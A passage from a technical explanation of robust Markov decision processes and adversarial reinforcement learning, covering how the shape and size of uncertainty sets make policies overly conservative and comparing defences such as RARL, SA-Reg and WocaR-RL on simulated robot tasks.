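For an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities for all the actions in a state together. The agent may then do better by randomising, so the operator maximises over probabilities of actions:

(Tv)(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over P in U(s) of Σ over a of π(a|s) × Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

In the earlier example with the good and bad states, let γ be 0.9 and p be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent always takes the first action, the adversary sets p to 0, and if it always takes the second, the adversary sets p to 1. The return is 0 in both cases. If the agent instead chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin at every visit to the start state, it reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and its expected return is about 2.37. No policy has a higher worst-case return, because every policy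 has this same expected return when p = 0.5.

Randomising gives no advantage when the set is (s,a)-rectangular. The adversary can then minimise the value of each action separately, so the value of a mixture of actions is the average of their minimum values, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The backup also needs less computation, since the agent compares one number per action instead of solving a small game in every state.

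Memory can help too, if the uncertainty set has gaps. Suppose p is either 0 or 1. The agent can toss a coin on its first visit, see where its action leads, and choose correctly from then on. Its worst-case return rises from 2.37 to about 4.29. When p can take any value in between, the adversary can choose 0.5, and the agent's observations don't help it. Grand-Clément proves that a policy without memory is always optimal if the s-rectangular set is compact and convex, meaning it contains its boundary and every mixture of its models.

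Under the same conditions, U contains a model for which the robust policy is also optimal in the ordinary sense. This model corresponds to Wald's least favourable prior. However, solving the ordinary MDP for this model may not produce a robust policy. In the example, the model has p = 0.5, so always taking the first action is as good as tossing a coin under that model, but its worst-case return is 0.

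### How badly can the nominal policy fail?

Panaganti and Kalathil prove that ignoring model error can greatly reduce worst-case return. They show that in some robust MDP with only two models, the nominal one and one alternative, the nominally optimal policy has a worst-case return at least c/(1 − γ) below that of the robust policy, where c is a positive constant. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the shortfall is as large as it can be, apart from the constant.

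Their proof uses an MDP with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, left and right. The agent starts in state 0, where going left keeps it in place for a reward of 0. Going right takes it to state 1 for a reward of −100γ/99, which is slightly below −1 if γ is close to 1. In state 1, going right earns a reward of 1. Under the nominal model the agent then stays in state 1 and can collect this reward at every step. Under the alternative model it returns to state 0 and has to take the negative reward again to get back to state 1.

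The nominally optimal policy is always to go right. Under the alternative model, each round trip loses a little because the penalty slightly exceeds the discounted reward. The agent repeats the trip forever, so the losses add up to γ/(99(1 − γ²)), which is at least γ/(198(1 − γ)). The robust policy stays in state 0 and earns zero return under either model.

| Policy, with γ = 0.99 | Nominal return | Worst-case return |
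|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 98 | −0.5 |
| Stay in state 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the robust policy gives up 98 in nominal return to gain 0.5 in the worst case, which is overly conservative by almost any standard. Both amounts grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so the ratio stays close to 200 to 1 as γ approaches 1. The theorem concerns only the worst-case return and does not limit how much return the robust policy loses under the nominal model.

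The lopsided ratio comes from these particular rewards. If going right from state 0 carried a penalty of 2, the nominally optimal policy would have a nominal return of 97 and a worst-case return of about −51. Staying in state 0 would then give up 97 to avoid a loss of about 51, which many designers would accept if they took the alternative model seriously.

Panaganti and Kalathil also tested robust policies on two standard problems, with 1,000 trials in each setting. In one, a gambler bets on coin flips and tries to reach $100 before going broke. The nominal probability of heads was 0.6, and as the researchers lowered it, the non-robust policy's success rate fell drastically while the robust policy did consistently better. In the other, an agent tries to cross a frozen lake without falling through weak ice. The agent planned with a 0.4 probability of moving in the intended direction, but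 the test lowered this to 0.2 and added random actions. The robust policy again did consistently better as the random actions became more frequent. Both tests made the environment worse than the nominal one, and robust policies help most under such changes.

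## How the shape and size of the uncertainty set create caution

Derman and colleagues trace overly conservative policies to two features of the uncertainty sets that designers use. One is rectangularity, which lets the adversary pick the worst model in each state regardless of its choices in other states. The other is excessive size, which is common because good sets are hard to construct.

One example of rectangularity is a chess player who prepares for the worst reply in every position separately. Some of these positions could never occur in the same game, so the player may end up preparing for an opponent who could not exist.

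### Ten risky steps

Consider an agent that can take a sure return of 7 or attempt a chain of ten steps, which pays 10 if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise. Under the nominal model each step fails with probability 0.01, but the designer thinks the true figure could be as high as 0.05 at any step. The agent's choice depends on how many steps can be at their worst in the same model:

| Steps with failure probability 0.05 | Chance of success | Expected return of the chain | Robust choice |
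|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 9.04 | Chain |
| 2 | 0.833 | 8.33 | Chain |
| 6 | 0.706 | 7.06 | Chain |
| 7 | 0.678 | 6.78 | Sure 7 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 5.99 | Sure 7 |

A rectangular set that allows 0.05 at each step also allows it at all ten steps at once, so the agent refuses the chain. It gives up 2.04 of nominal return to raise its worst-case return by 1.01. It would take the chain if it allowed for only two bad steps.

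The last row is very unlikely if each step independently has a 5% chance of being bad. All ten steps are then bad in about one in ten trillion cases, and more than two are bad in only 1.2% of cases. With these chances, the chain's expected return is 8.86.

The difference grows with the length of the task. With 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.605 under the nominal model and 0.557 with two bad steps, but only 0.077 if every step is bad. A designer who allows for a modest error at each step can therefore end up allowing for a very large error over the whole task.

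To explain the problem, Kumar and colleagues compare a ball of models around the nominal one with the smallest rectangular set, or box, that contains it. Models near the corners of the box have large errors in every state at once. A circle fills 79% of its square and a ball 52% of its cube, but a ten-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25% of its box. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ball's share of the box shrinks exponentially with the number of states.

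In the chain, the agent's choice depends more on how far the uncertainty set extends towards the corner where all ten failure probabilities are high than on the set's volume, because the adversary needs only one bad model. Suppose the ten probabilities can exceed 0.01 by amounts whose squares add up to at most 0.04². The adversary can still raise any single probability to 0.05, but it does the most damage by raising all ten equally, and then each reaches only about 0.023. The chance of success is then 0.795, so the agent takes the chain. The smallest box containing this ball lets the adversary raise all ten probabilities to 0.05, and the agent then refuses the chain.

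### When the steps share a cause

All ten steps might take place on the same warehouse floor, and the designer might not know how slippery it is. If a slippery floor makes every step riskier, the worst floor raises all ten failure probabilities to 0.05. The return of 5.99 is then a realistic worst case, and an agent that allows for only two bad steps underestimates the danger.

Now suppose that five of the steps are riskier on a slippery floor and the other five on a rough one. Either floor raises the failure probability to 0.05 for one group and leaves it at 0.01 for the other. The worst floor gives an expected return of 7.36, so the agent should take the chain. With a rectangular set, the agent still refuses, because the set includes a floor that is slippery under the first group and rough under the second. A link between states therefore makes the agent less cautious only if it stops the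 adversary from doing the most damage in every state at once.

### Factor-based sets in two experiments

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, proposed a way to link states without making the problem intractable. They write the transition probabilities as mixtures of a few underlying distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ over i of uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′)

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are fixed, and each factor wᵢ varies independently within its own set. Several states can share a factor, so an error in it affects all of them. For example, a patient's genes may affect how an illness progresses at every stage. Goyal and Grand-Clement show that a version of robust value iteration can find the best policy, and that this policy can be deterministic.

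They compared this approach with s-rectangular planning on two problems, scaling the returns so that the policy that is optimal for the nominal model earns 100 under that model. In both problems, the designer limits how far any single probability can deviate from its nominal value.

In the machine-replacement problem, a machine deteriorates through eight states, and the owner decides at each step whether to repair it. The reward is 20 in each of the first seven states, 0 in the eighth, 18 during a normal repair, and 10 during a long one.

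| Machine replacement | Deviation 0.05 | Deviation 0.07 | Deviation 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case in factor-based set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| Nominal policy, worst case in s-rectangular set | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| Factor-based policy, nominal return | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Factor-based policy, worst case in its own set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| s-rectangular policy, nominal return | 99.28 | 98.53 | 97.81 |
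| s-rectangular policy, worst case in its own set | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 |

The factor-based policy was identical to the nominal one, which led Goyal and Grand-Clement to suggest that robustness may be unnecessary in this problem. The s-rectangular policy lost 2.19 of nominal return and gained 1.16 in the worst case at a deviation of 0.09. It lost 0.72 and gained 0.16 at a deviation of 0.05.

In the healthcare problem, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high drug dose for a patient in one of five states of health. A higher dose is more invasive and earns a lower reward, and all rewards stop if the patient dies. Small errors in the model matter much more in this problem.

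| Healthcare | Deviation 0.05 | Deviation 0.07 | Deviation 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case in factor-based set | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| Nominal policy, worst case in s-rectangular set | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| Factor-based policy, nominal return | 100.00 | 92.92 | 92.92 |
| Factor-based policy, worst case in its own set | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| s-rectangular policy, nominal return | 91.48 | 91.35 | 89.56 |
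| s-rectangular policy, worst case in its own set | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |

At a deviation of 0.09, s-rectangular planning lowered the nominal return from 100 to 89.56 and raised the worst-case return from 31.51 to 38.69. The factor-based policy had a higher nominal return, 92.92, but raised the worst-case return only from 35.63 to 36.56. It therefore lost 7.6 units of nominal return for each unit of worst-case return gained, compared with about 1.5 for the s-rectangular policy. By this measure the factor-based policy is more conservative, although Goyal and Grand-Clement present the factor-based approach as less conservative.

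Their case rests partly on a further test with models that no adversary had chosen. They drew 10,000 random models around the nominal one and averaged each policy's return. In one version the errors had the same low-rank structure as the factors, and in the other every probability could vary separately. At a deviation of 0.09 the averages were as follows:

| Problem | Errors in the random models | Factor-based policy | s-rectangular policy |
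|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | Low-rank | 99.86 | 97.69 |
| Machine replacement | Separate | 97.55 | 95.79 |
| Healthcare | Low-rank | 91.26 | 87.26 |
| Healthcare | Separate | 73.77 | 64.94 |

The factor-based policy did better in every comparison, including those with separate errors, which resemble the errors the s-rectangular policy guards against. Goyal and Grand-Clement suggest that the s-rectangular policy may sacrifice performance under other plausible models to do better under the worst one. These averages over random models measure how much performance the protection loses in ordinary cases, but not how well either policy performs under the worst model. The worst-case figures are also hard to compare across the two approaches, because neither uncertainty set contains the other.

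### Factor-based sets have a rectangular equivalent

The links between states do not explain the difference between the two policies. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that replacing a factor-based set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it leaves every policy's worst-case return unchanged, as long as the rewards do not depend on the next state.

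This is surprising, because the larger set lets the adversary use a different version of the same factor in every state. But the adversary gains nothing from this freedom. To do the most damage, it wants each factor to have the lowest possible expected next value:

Σ over s′ of wᵢ(s′) v(s′)

The sum does not involve the current state or action, so the version of wᵢ that is worst in one state is worst in every state. An adversary that is free to vary its choice therefore makes the same choice everywhere. If the reward depends on the next state, r(s, a, s′) enters the sum, so different versions can be worst in different states and the equivalence fails.

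In both of Goyal and Grand-Clement's problems, the reward depends only on the state and action, so a rectangular planner that used the replacement set would have given every policy the same worst-case return as the factor-based planner. The two approaches differed because their sets allowed different errors within each state.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that rectangular sets are the only ones that dynamic programming (solving a Bellman equation by repeated backups) can handle whatever the rewards are. They argue that this weakens the practical case for factor-based sets. Such a set may still describe the designer's uncertainty more naturally, but it does not provide a new way to assess policies.

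### Limiting the number of bad steps

The chain needs a different kind of constraint across steps, one that prevents them all from being bad at once. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) let the parameters deviate from their nominal values in at most D states. Setting D = 0 gives the nominal model, D = 2 gives the set used by the agent that allowed for two bad steps, and D equal to the number of states gives the rectangular set.

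If the adversary must decide in advance which states deviate, finding the best policy is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty in each state is only a line segment between two models. The problem is tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. Mannor and colleagues also study an adaptive version, in which the adversary decides during the run and the limit on deviations applies to decision steps instead of states. The agent learns of each deviation after it happens, much as a helicopter crew would notice a storm.

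The adaptive version is easier to solve because the agent can keep count. Let d be the number of deviations the adversary has left. The value of a state s at step t is

v_t(s, d) = max over a of min { q(p⁰, r⁰, d), min over (p, r) in U(s) of q(p, r, d − 1) }

where p⁰ and r⁰ are the nominal parameters, and q(p, r, d) is the immediate reward r plus the expected next value under p, with d deviations left. At each step the adversary either leaves the parameters alone or uses up one deviation to make them worse. When d reaches 0, the agent plans with the nominal model. The policy can therefore become less cautious after something has gone wrong, whereas a rectangular planner expects the same trouble at every later step.

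To choose D, the designer can use a bound that Mannor and colleagues prove. If each state deviates independently and the expected number of deviations is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of deviations is no more than

m + ⅓ log(1/δ) × [ 1 + √(1 + 18m / log(1/δ)) ]

For ten steps with a 5% chance each, m is 0.5. With δ = 0.05 the bound is about 3.5, so D = 3 is enough, though an exact calculation shows that D = 2 would also be enough. The agent takes the chain with either value. For 1,000 steps the bound is about 68, so the designer needs to guard against bad parameters at fewer than 7% of the steps.

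Mannor and colleagues stress that their method requires no information about probability distributions. That is true once the designer has chosen D, but choosing it with this bound requires knowing the chance of a deviation at each step. The bound also assumes that deviations are independent, so D = 2 would not protect against a slippery floor that can disrupt every step. When the nominal model comes from limited data, almost every estimate is slightly wrong, so a strict count would treat nearly every state as deviating. Mannor and colleagues partly address this problem by extending the adaptive version to fractional deviations.

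### How data become a radius

Even a set with a sensible shape can be far too large. A common choice is to include every distribution within some L1 distance of the observed frequencies, for each state and action. The L1 distance is twice the total variation. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius as

√( (2/n) × log( |S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

where n is the number of samples for that state and action, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the set contains the true model. The formula follows from three steps:

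1. Take any group of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true probability of the group exceeds its observed frequency by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2).
2. The L1 distance can reach ε only if this happens for some group. There are 2^|S| groups, so the chance is at most 2^|S| × exp(−nε²/2).
3. The set must hold for all |S||A| pairs of state and action together, so the designer multiplies by |S||A|, sets the result equal to δ and solves for ε.

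With 10 states, 2 actions, 100 samples per state-action pair and 95% confidence, the standard set has a radius of about 0.51. The adversary can therefore move about a quarter of the probability in every state. If the ten next states are equally likely, the average L1 error of the estimate is about 0.24, less than half the radius.

Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 50% reduces the radius only from 0.51 to 0.46. The number of states matters much more, because the number of groups doubles with each additional state. With 100 states and the same 100 samples per pair, the radius is about 1.25, which lets the adversary move 62% of the probability. The designer would need about 600 samples per pair to bring the radius back to 0.51.

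Sets of this size can easily change what the agent does. In the worked backup, the agent switched from the risky action to the safe one, worth 7.5, once the adversary could move more than 0.15 of the probability. If this were one decision in the ten-state problem, 100 samples would let the adversary move about 0.25, so the risky action would be worth 6.5. The agent would need about 290 samples to choose the risky action.

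Size and shape also worsen each other's effects. If the adversary can move a quarter of the probability at each of the chain's ten steps, the worst-case chance of success falls from 0.599 to about 0.05.

An L1 set also does not limit which states can receive probability. The adversary may send a warehouse robot from the loading bay straight to the bottom of a stairwell across the building, because the stairwell is one of the states. A designer who knows that certain transitions are impossible should exclude them from the set.

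### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

Petrik and Russell argue that confidence regions protect against too much. They guarantee a lower bound on the return of every policy at once, whatever the state values are, but the designer needs the bound only for the policy the agent will use.

The simplest improvement from Petrik and Russell applies when the designer knows how the states rank from best to worst. An error then matters only if it shifts probability from better states to worse ones, so it is enough to consider 10 groups of next states instead of 1,024. The radius falls from 0.51 to 0.41, and with 100 states it falls from 1.25 to 0.51. But designers rarely know the full ranking in advance, and Petrik and Russell use this case mainly to explore the limits of the standard approach.

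Another method starts with prior knowledge about the transition probabilities and updates it with the data. It samples many plausible models from the resulting posterior distribution, measures how far each is from the average, and sets the radius to exclude only a fraction δ/(|S||A|) of them. An informative prior can make the set much smaller, but the guarantee then depends on that prior. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018) reported that Bayesian sets can lead to much tighter lower bounds on the return ("ambiguity set" is another name for an uncertainty set).

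Petrik and Russell go further with an algorithm called RSVF, short for "robustification with sensible value functions". It relies on the fact that the set does not have to contain the true model. The lower bound holds as long as, for every state and the action the policy takes there,

min over p in U(s, a) of Σ over s′ of p(s′) v(s′) ≤ Σ over s′ of P*(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where P* is the true model and v is the policy's robust value function. In other words, the worst distribution in the set must be at least as bad for this policy as the true one. Many errors in the model do not affect this comparison, such as a mistake about which of two equally good states comes next.

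For a single value function that the designer fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality needs no allowance for the 2^|S| groups of states. In a rough calculation with 100 samples, removing that allowance reduces the probability the adversary can move from 0.25 to the equivalent of 0.17 with 10 states, and from 0.62 to the equivalent of 0.20 with 100 states.

The best value function and the uncertainty set depend on each other, so RSVF starts with a guess at the value function, builds a small set that is safe for it, and solves the resulting robust MDP. If the set is not safe for the new value function, the algorithm adds that function to a list and enlarges the set until it is safe for every function on the list. It stops when the set is safe for the latest value function. Derman and colleagues object that the method is too slow for large problems. They also note that it works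 from a fixed batch of data, which it assumes came from a single unchanging model.

### When a KL set ignores the probabilities

The definition of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence explains why a large enough KL set turns planning against the worst model into planning for the worst path. The divergence of a distribution p from the nominal distribution p⁰ is

Σ over s′ of p(s′) log( p(s′) / p⁰(s′) )

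If p puts all its probability on a single next state s′, the divergence reduces to log(1/p⁰(s′)). The rarer s′ is under the nominal model, the larger the radius the adversary needs to make it certain. The threshold for the whole set therefore depends on the smallest positive transition probability.

For the risky action with a nominal failure probability of 0.1, the collapse occurs at log 10, or about 2.3:

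| KL radius | Highest failure probability allowed | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.09 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 1.76 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 2.30 | 1 | 0 |

The agent switches to the safe action, worth 7.5, at a radius of only about 0.09, so its choice can change long before the set collapses completely.

Because the threshold is a logarithm, making a disaster much rarer gives little protection against the collapse. The threshold rises from 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred to 13.8 for one in a million, so the radius only has to triple for an event 10,000 times rarer.

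Above the threshold, the agent needs to know only which next states are possible. According to *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, it then needs on the order of |S||A|/p samples for any desired accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors, where p is the smallest positive transition probability.

### The freezing robot

A similar collapse happens in physical space when a robot drives through a crowd. If a pedestrian can walk at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction, the places they might be form a circle whose radius grows by 1.5 metres every second. A person in the middle of a six-metre-wide corridor could reach either wall within two seconds. If the robot needs longer than that to get past, it cannot find a path that is safe in every case, so it stops.

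Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. When the environment is complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a usable path usually exists.

Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of each pedestrian, which would shrink the circles, are not enough to solve the problem. In a dense crowd, the gaps may be too small even if the robot predicts everyone's path accurately. People get through because they make room for one another, so Trautman and Krause modelled the movements of the robot and the pedestrians jointly. A planner that treats each pedestrian as independent makes an error much like that of a rectangular set, which combines movements that would not occur together.

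### Dangers outside the set

A larger set makes the policy more cautious, but it makes the agent safer only if it covers the dangers that actually exist. Suppose that the sure alternative to the ten-step chain pays 5 instead of 7. The agent now takes the chain, because its worst-case return is 5.99. If each step really fails with probability 0.10, which is outside the set, the expected return is only 3.49. (A true probability of 0.005 is also outside the set, but it does no harm.)

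An agent can also be cautious and unsafe at the same time. Suppose the sure payoff is 7 again, and the designer has 100 recorded trials of each step in the chain, with one failure per step. A KL set with a radius of about 0.041 lets the adversary raise every failure probability to 0.05, so the agent refuses the chain. The sure option paid 7 in all 100 of its own trials, so its KL set contains only the model in which it always pays 7. If it actually has a 1% chance of a disaster with a return of −1,000, there is about a 37% chance that the disaster would not occur in any of the 100 trials. The agent would then choose an option with a true expected return of about −3 over a chain with an expected return of 9.04.

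Increasing the radius would not help. The KL divergence is infinite for any model that allows an outcome with zero nominal probability, so the disaster stays outside the set at every radius. A larger radius only makes the chain look worse, which gives the agent even more reason to choose the dangerous option.

An L1 set could include the disaster only if the designer had listed it as a possible next state. The adversary could then also move probability towards the disaster from every step of the chain, so both options would look terrible. To tell them apart, the designer would need some knowledge of where the disaster can happen, which a larger radius does not provide.

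## Training neural-network policies against an adversary

Robust value iteration computes a minimum for every state and action, which is impractical for a simulated walking robot whose state consists of 17 joint angles and velocities. Deep reinforcement learning instead uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an action. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps that increase the return.

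In this section, a policy's worst-case return is its lowest expected return over all the disturbances an adversary could apply within a fixed budget. Designers often approximate this minimum by training a second network as the adversary. The trained adversary may not find the most damaging disturbance, so a policy's return against it can be higher than the worst-case return.

### Adversaries that apply forces

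*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, a method for simulated robots. Its premise is that an error in the model acts on a robot much like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, an extra force acts on the robot's feet against the direction of motion. A policy that withstands every force up to some strength should therefore cope with many modelling errors.

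The agent and the adversary observe the same state and act at the same time. The objective is

max over μ, min over ν, of E[ Σ r(s, a¹, a²) ]

where μ is the agent's policy, ν is the adversary's policy, and a¹ and a² are their actions. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. In the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the adversary pushes on the foot. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, it pushes on the torso and both feet. The budget is the largest force it can apply.

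Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Run them together for a number of rounds, updating only the agent's weights to raise the return.
3. Freeze the agent and run them together again, updating only the adversary's weights to lower the return.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the policies settle or the training budget runs out.

The adversary has to keep learning, or the agent could adapt to its particular behaviour. Some of its tactics were subtle. In a task where a cart balances a pole, when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling.

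Alternating updates can also cycle. Suppose the agent leans by an amount x between −1 and 1, the adversary pushes with a force y in the same range, and the return is xy. If y = 1, the agent learns to play x = 1. The adversary then switches to y = −1, the agent follows with x = −1, and so on. The worst-case optimum is x = 0, which returns 0 against any push, but the updates never reach it if each side adapts fully to the other. After each of its updates, the agent's return is 1 against the current adversary and −1 against the next one.

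*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that RARL can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The problem is generally even harder with neural networks, because either the policy or the adversary can get stuck in a local optimum.

### Adversaries that change actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere with the agent's own actions. In one version, the adversary takes control at each step with probability α. In the other, the robot carries out a blend of the two actions,

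(1 − α)a + αā

where a is the agent's action and ā is the adversary's. Tessler and colleagues compare the takeover version to a sudden push and the blended version to a constant force, such as extra weight. In both, α is the budget, and the agent maximises its expected return against the worst adversary.

The takeover version has the same optimal values as Gaskett's β-pessimistic mixture with β = α, but uses a neural network instead of a table of values. It is also a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. It always has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas the agent may have to randomise in the blended version.

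Even a modest α can weaken the agent considerably. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and α = 0.1. If the agent commands 1 and the adversary commands −1, the motor receives 0.8, a fifth less than the agent commanded. At α = 0.5, the adversary can cancel every command.

In a test on Hopper, Tessler and colleagues trained policies with α from 0.01 to 0.2, then changed the robot's mass. The takeover version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The blended version showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could alter the results radically.

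### Adversaries that change observations

An adversary can also falsify the robot's sensor readings without disturbing the robot itself. When the true state is s, the adversary may show the agent any state ŝ in which each coordinate is within a budget ε of its true value.

Suppose a delivery robot has to brake whenever it is less than 1 metre from the kerb, and the adversary can change the distance reading by up to 0.2 metres. To be safe, the robot must brake at any reading below 1.2 metres, so it brakes slightly too early when the sensor is accurate. If the adversary can change the reading by up to 2 metres, the robot must brake at any reading below 3 metres, and in a narrow street it never moves.

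Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compare several defences against such attacks. One of them, SA-Reg, comes from a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. It needs no trained adversary and instead adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

ordinary loss + λ × average over s of [ max over ŝ of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ) ]

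Here D measures how much the action probabilities change when the agent sees ŝ instead of s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The agent learns to act almost the same way whichever permitted reading it gets.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues went on to train an adversary with a method called ATLA. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an alternating loop like RARL's, except that the adversary changes the agent's observation instead of applying a force. The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's return, and ε limits the size of each change. A variant, ATLA-SA, adds a penalty like SA-Reg's and gives the agent a memory of 100 steps, which it can use to detect consistent sensor errors.

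WocaR-RL (2022), short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, estimates the damage without collecting any attacked runs. Alongside the ordinary values, it learns the value of each action under the worst future attacks. For a policy without randomness, this value satisfies

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ r + γ min over ŝ of Q_wc(s′, π(ŝ)) ]

where ŝ ranges over the false readings permitted in the next state s′. The minimum therefore covers only the actions that a false reading could provoke. The training loss rewards actions with a high Q_wc as well as those with a high ordinary return.

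### Where the caution comes from

Suppose a robot gets a return of 10 for walking, 3 for bracing itself and standing still, and 0 for falling. A well-trained walking robot stays upright under pushes of up to 50 newtons, and a braced robot stays upright under pushes of up to 100 newtons.

| Largest push allowed | Walking, worst case | Bracing, worst case | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 10 | 3 | Walk |
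| 40 N | 10 | 3 | Walk |
| 60 N | 0 | 3 | Brace |
| 120 N | 0 | 0 | Tie |

If real pushes never exceed 30 newtons, a designer who sets the adversary's budget at 60 newtons gives up 7 units of return without gaining any real protection. The objective itself causes this caution, so better training would not remove it. At 120 newtons, the robot falls whatever it does, so it cannot learn from experience to prefer one policy to the other. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from doing the task.

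Even when the adversary's force budget is right, the calculation of the worst case may be too pessimistic. Suppose a robot is trained against forces of up to 40 newtons and can walk safely under all of them. If the method can guarantee safe walking only up to 35 newtons, the robot will learn to brace instead of walk.

The bound behind SA-Reg illustrates how large this error can be. Andam and colleagues correct a constant in the original version and prove that an attack lowers the return by at most

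2 max|r| / (1 − γ)² × average over s of D

where D is the total variation between the action probabilities with and without the attack. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000. No two returns can differ by more than 200 in such a problem, so the bound is useless once the average D exceeds 0.01. If the designer used this multiplier as the weight λ, the agent would avoid changing its actions between similar states at almost any cost in return. Designers usually choose a smaller λ by trial and error.

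Radial, another of the defences, is pessimistic for a different reason. It computes a guaranteed range for the probability of each action under attack. It then assumes that every better-than-average action has its lowest probability and every worse-than-average action its highest. No single false reading may be able to produce all these probabilities at once, so the agent may be guarding against an impossible attack, as it does with many rectangular sets.

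### When training fails

A robot may also brace because it never learned to walk properly. Suppose the adversary can push with up to 40 newtons, which a good walker would withstand, but a beginner falls over at 10. If the adversary knocks the beginner down on every attempt, walking always returns 0 and bracing returns 3. The robot then learns to brace, which looks the same as caution from the outside, even though walking well would have a higher worst-case return.

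Tessler and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of training. They normally updated the agent several times for each update of the adversary. In theory, the takeover version should give the same result if the adversary gets the extra updates instead, but in practice performance fell. The unchanged objective cannot explain this drop. They suggest that the agent had too few updates, or that a better-trained adversary led it more quickly to a poor solution.

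When Chen and colleagues reimplemented RARL, they limited the adversary in some tasks. In a maze task, the adversary had a warm-up period of 50,000 steps and a 25% probability of applying no force. In one version of a car-racing task, the agent received five blocks of updates for every one the adversary received, and the probability of no force was 50%. These settings presumably give the agent a chance to learn the task first, but they also mean it no longer trains against the worst case at every step.

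Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, blame overly conservative agents and unstable training partly on treating the agent and adversary as moving simultaneously. They instead train the agent to account for how the adversary will respond to its policy, and the adversary's reward is not simply the negative of the agent's. They aim for environments that are challenging but solvable, and report more stable training in robot control and highway merging.

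### Returns with and without attack

Andam and colleagues retrained several defences for 2 million steps each, with identical policy networks. They then attacked each finished policy with 2,328 adversaries, whereas they cite earlier studies that used 30, 50 or 216. The table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return across three families of attack:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
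|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |

WocaR-RL on its own had high returns without an attack and very low returns under attack, so optimising an estimate of the worst case does not guarantee a good worst case. On HalfCheetah, adding SA-Reg lowered the return without an attack by 880 and raised the return under attack by 4,485, a trade-off few designers would call overly conservative.

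The trade-off looks much worse on Hopper. WocaR-RL with SA-Reg had an undisturbed return 409 lower than SA-Reg alone, and a return under attack only 22 higher. That gain may be noise, because SA-Reg's return under attack had a standard deviation of more than 600 in two of the three attack families.

On Walker2d, Radial's return was about 3,000 lower than SA-Reg's without an attack and only 142 higher under attack. WocaR-RL with SA-Reg, using a network of the same size, beat Radial by about 1,700 without an attack and 3,900 with one, so the worst-case objective did not require Radial's lower return. Poor training or a loose approximation is a more likely explanation than extreme caution.

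Requiring more robustness can also make training worse. Andam and colleagues tried a version of Radial that limits how far an attack may lower the return. On HalfCheetah, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% reduced the return under one family of attacks from 4,680 to 888.

These comparisons do not include an ordinary policy trained without a defence, so they cannot show the full loss in performance from training for robustness. Andam and colleagues also chose which policies to report partly by how well they withstood attacks, so all the methods probably look better than they would in a typical training run.

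### When adversarial training improves ordinary performance

Adversarial training sometimes raises the return even when nobody disturbs the robot. Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with ordinary training by the same algorithm and reported the undisturbed return of the best policy from each:

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
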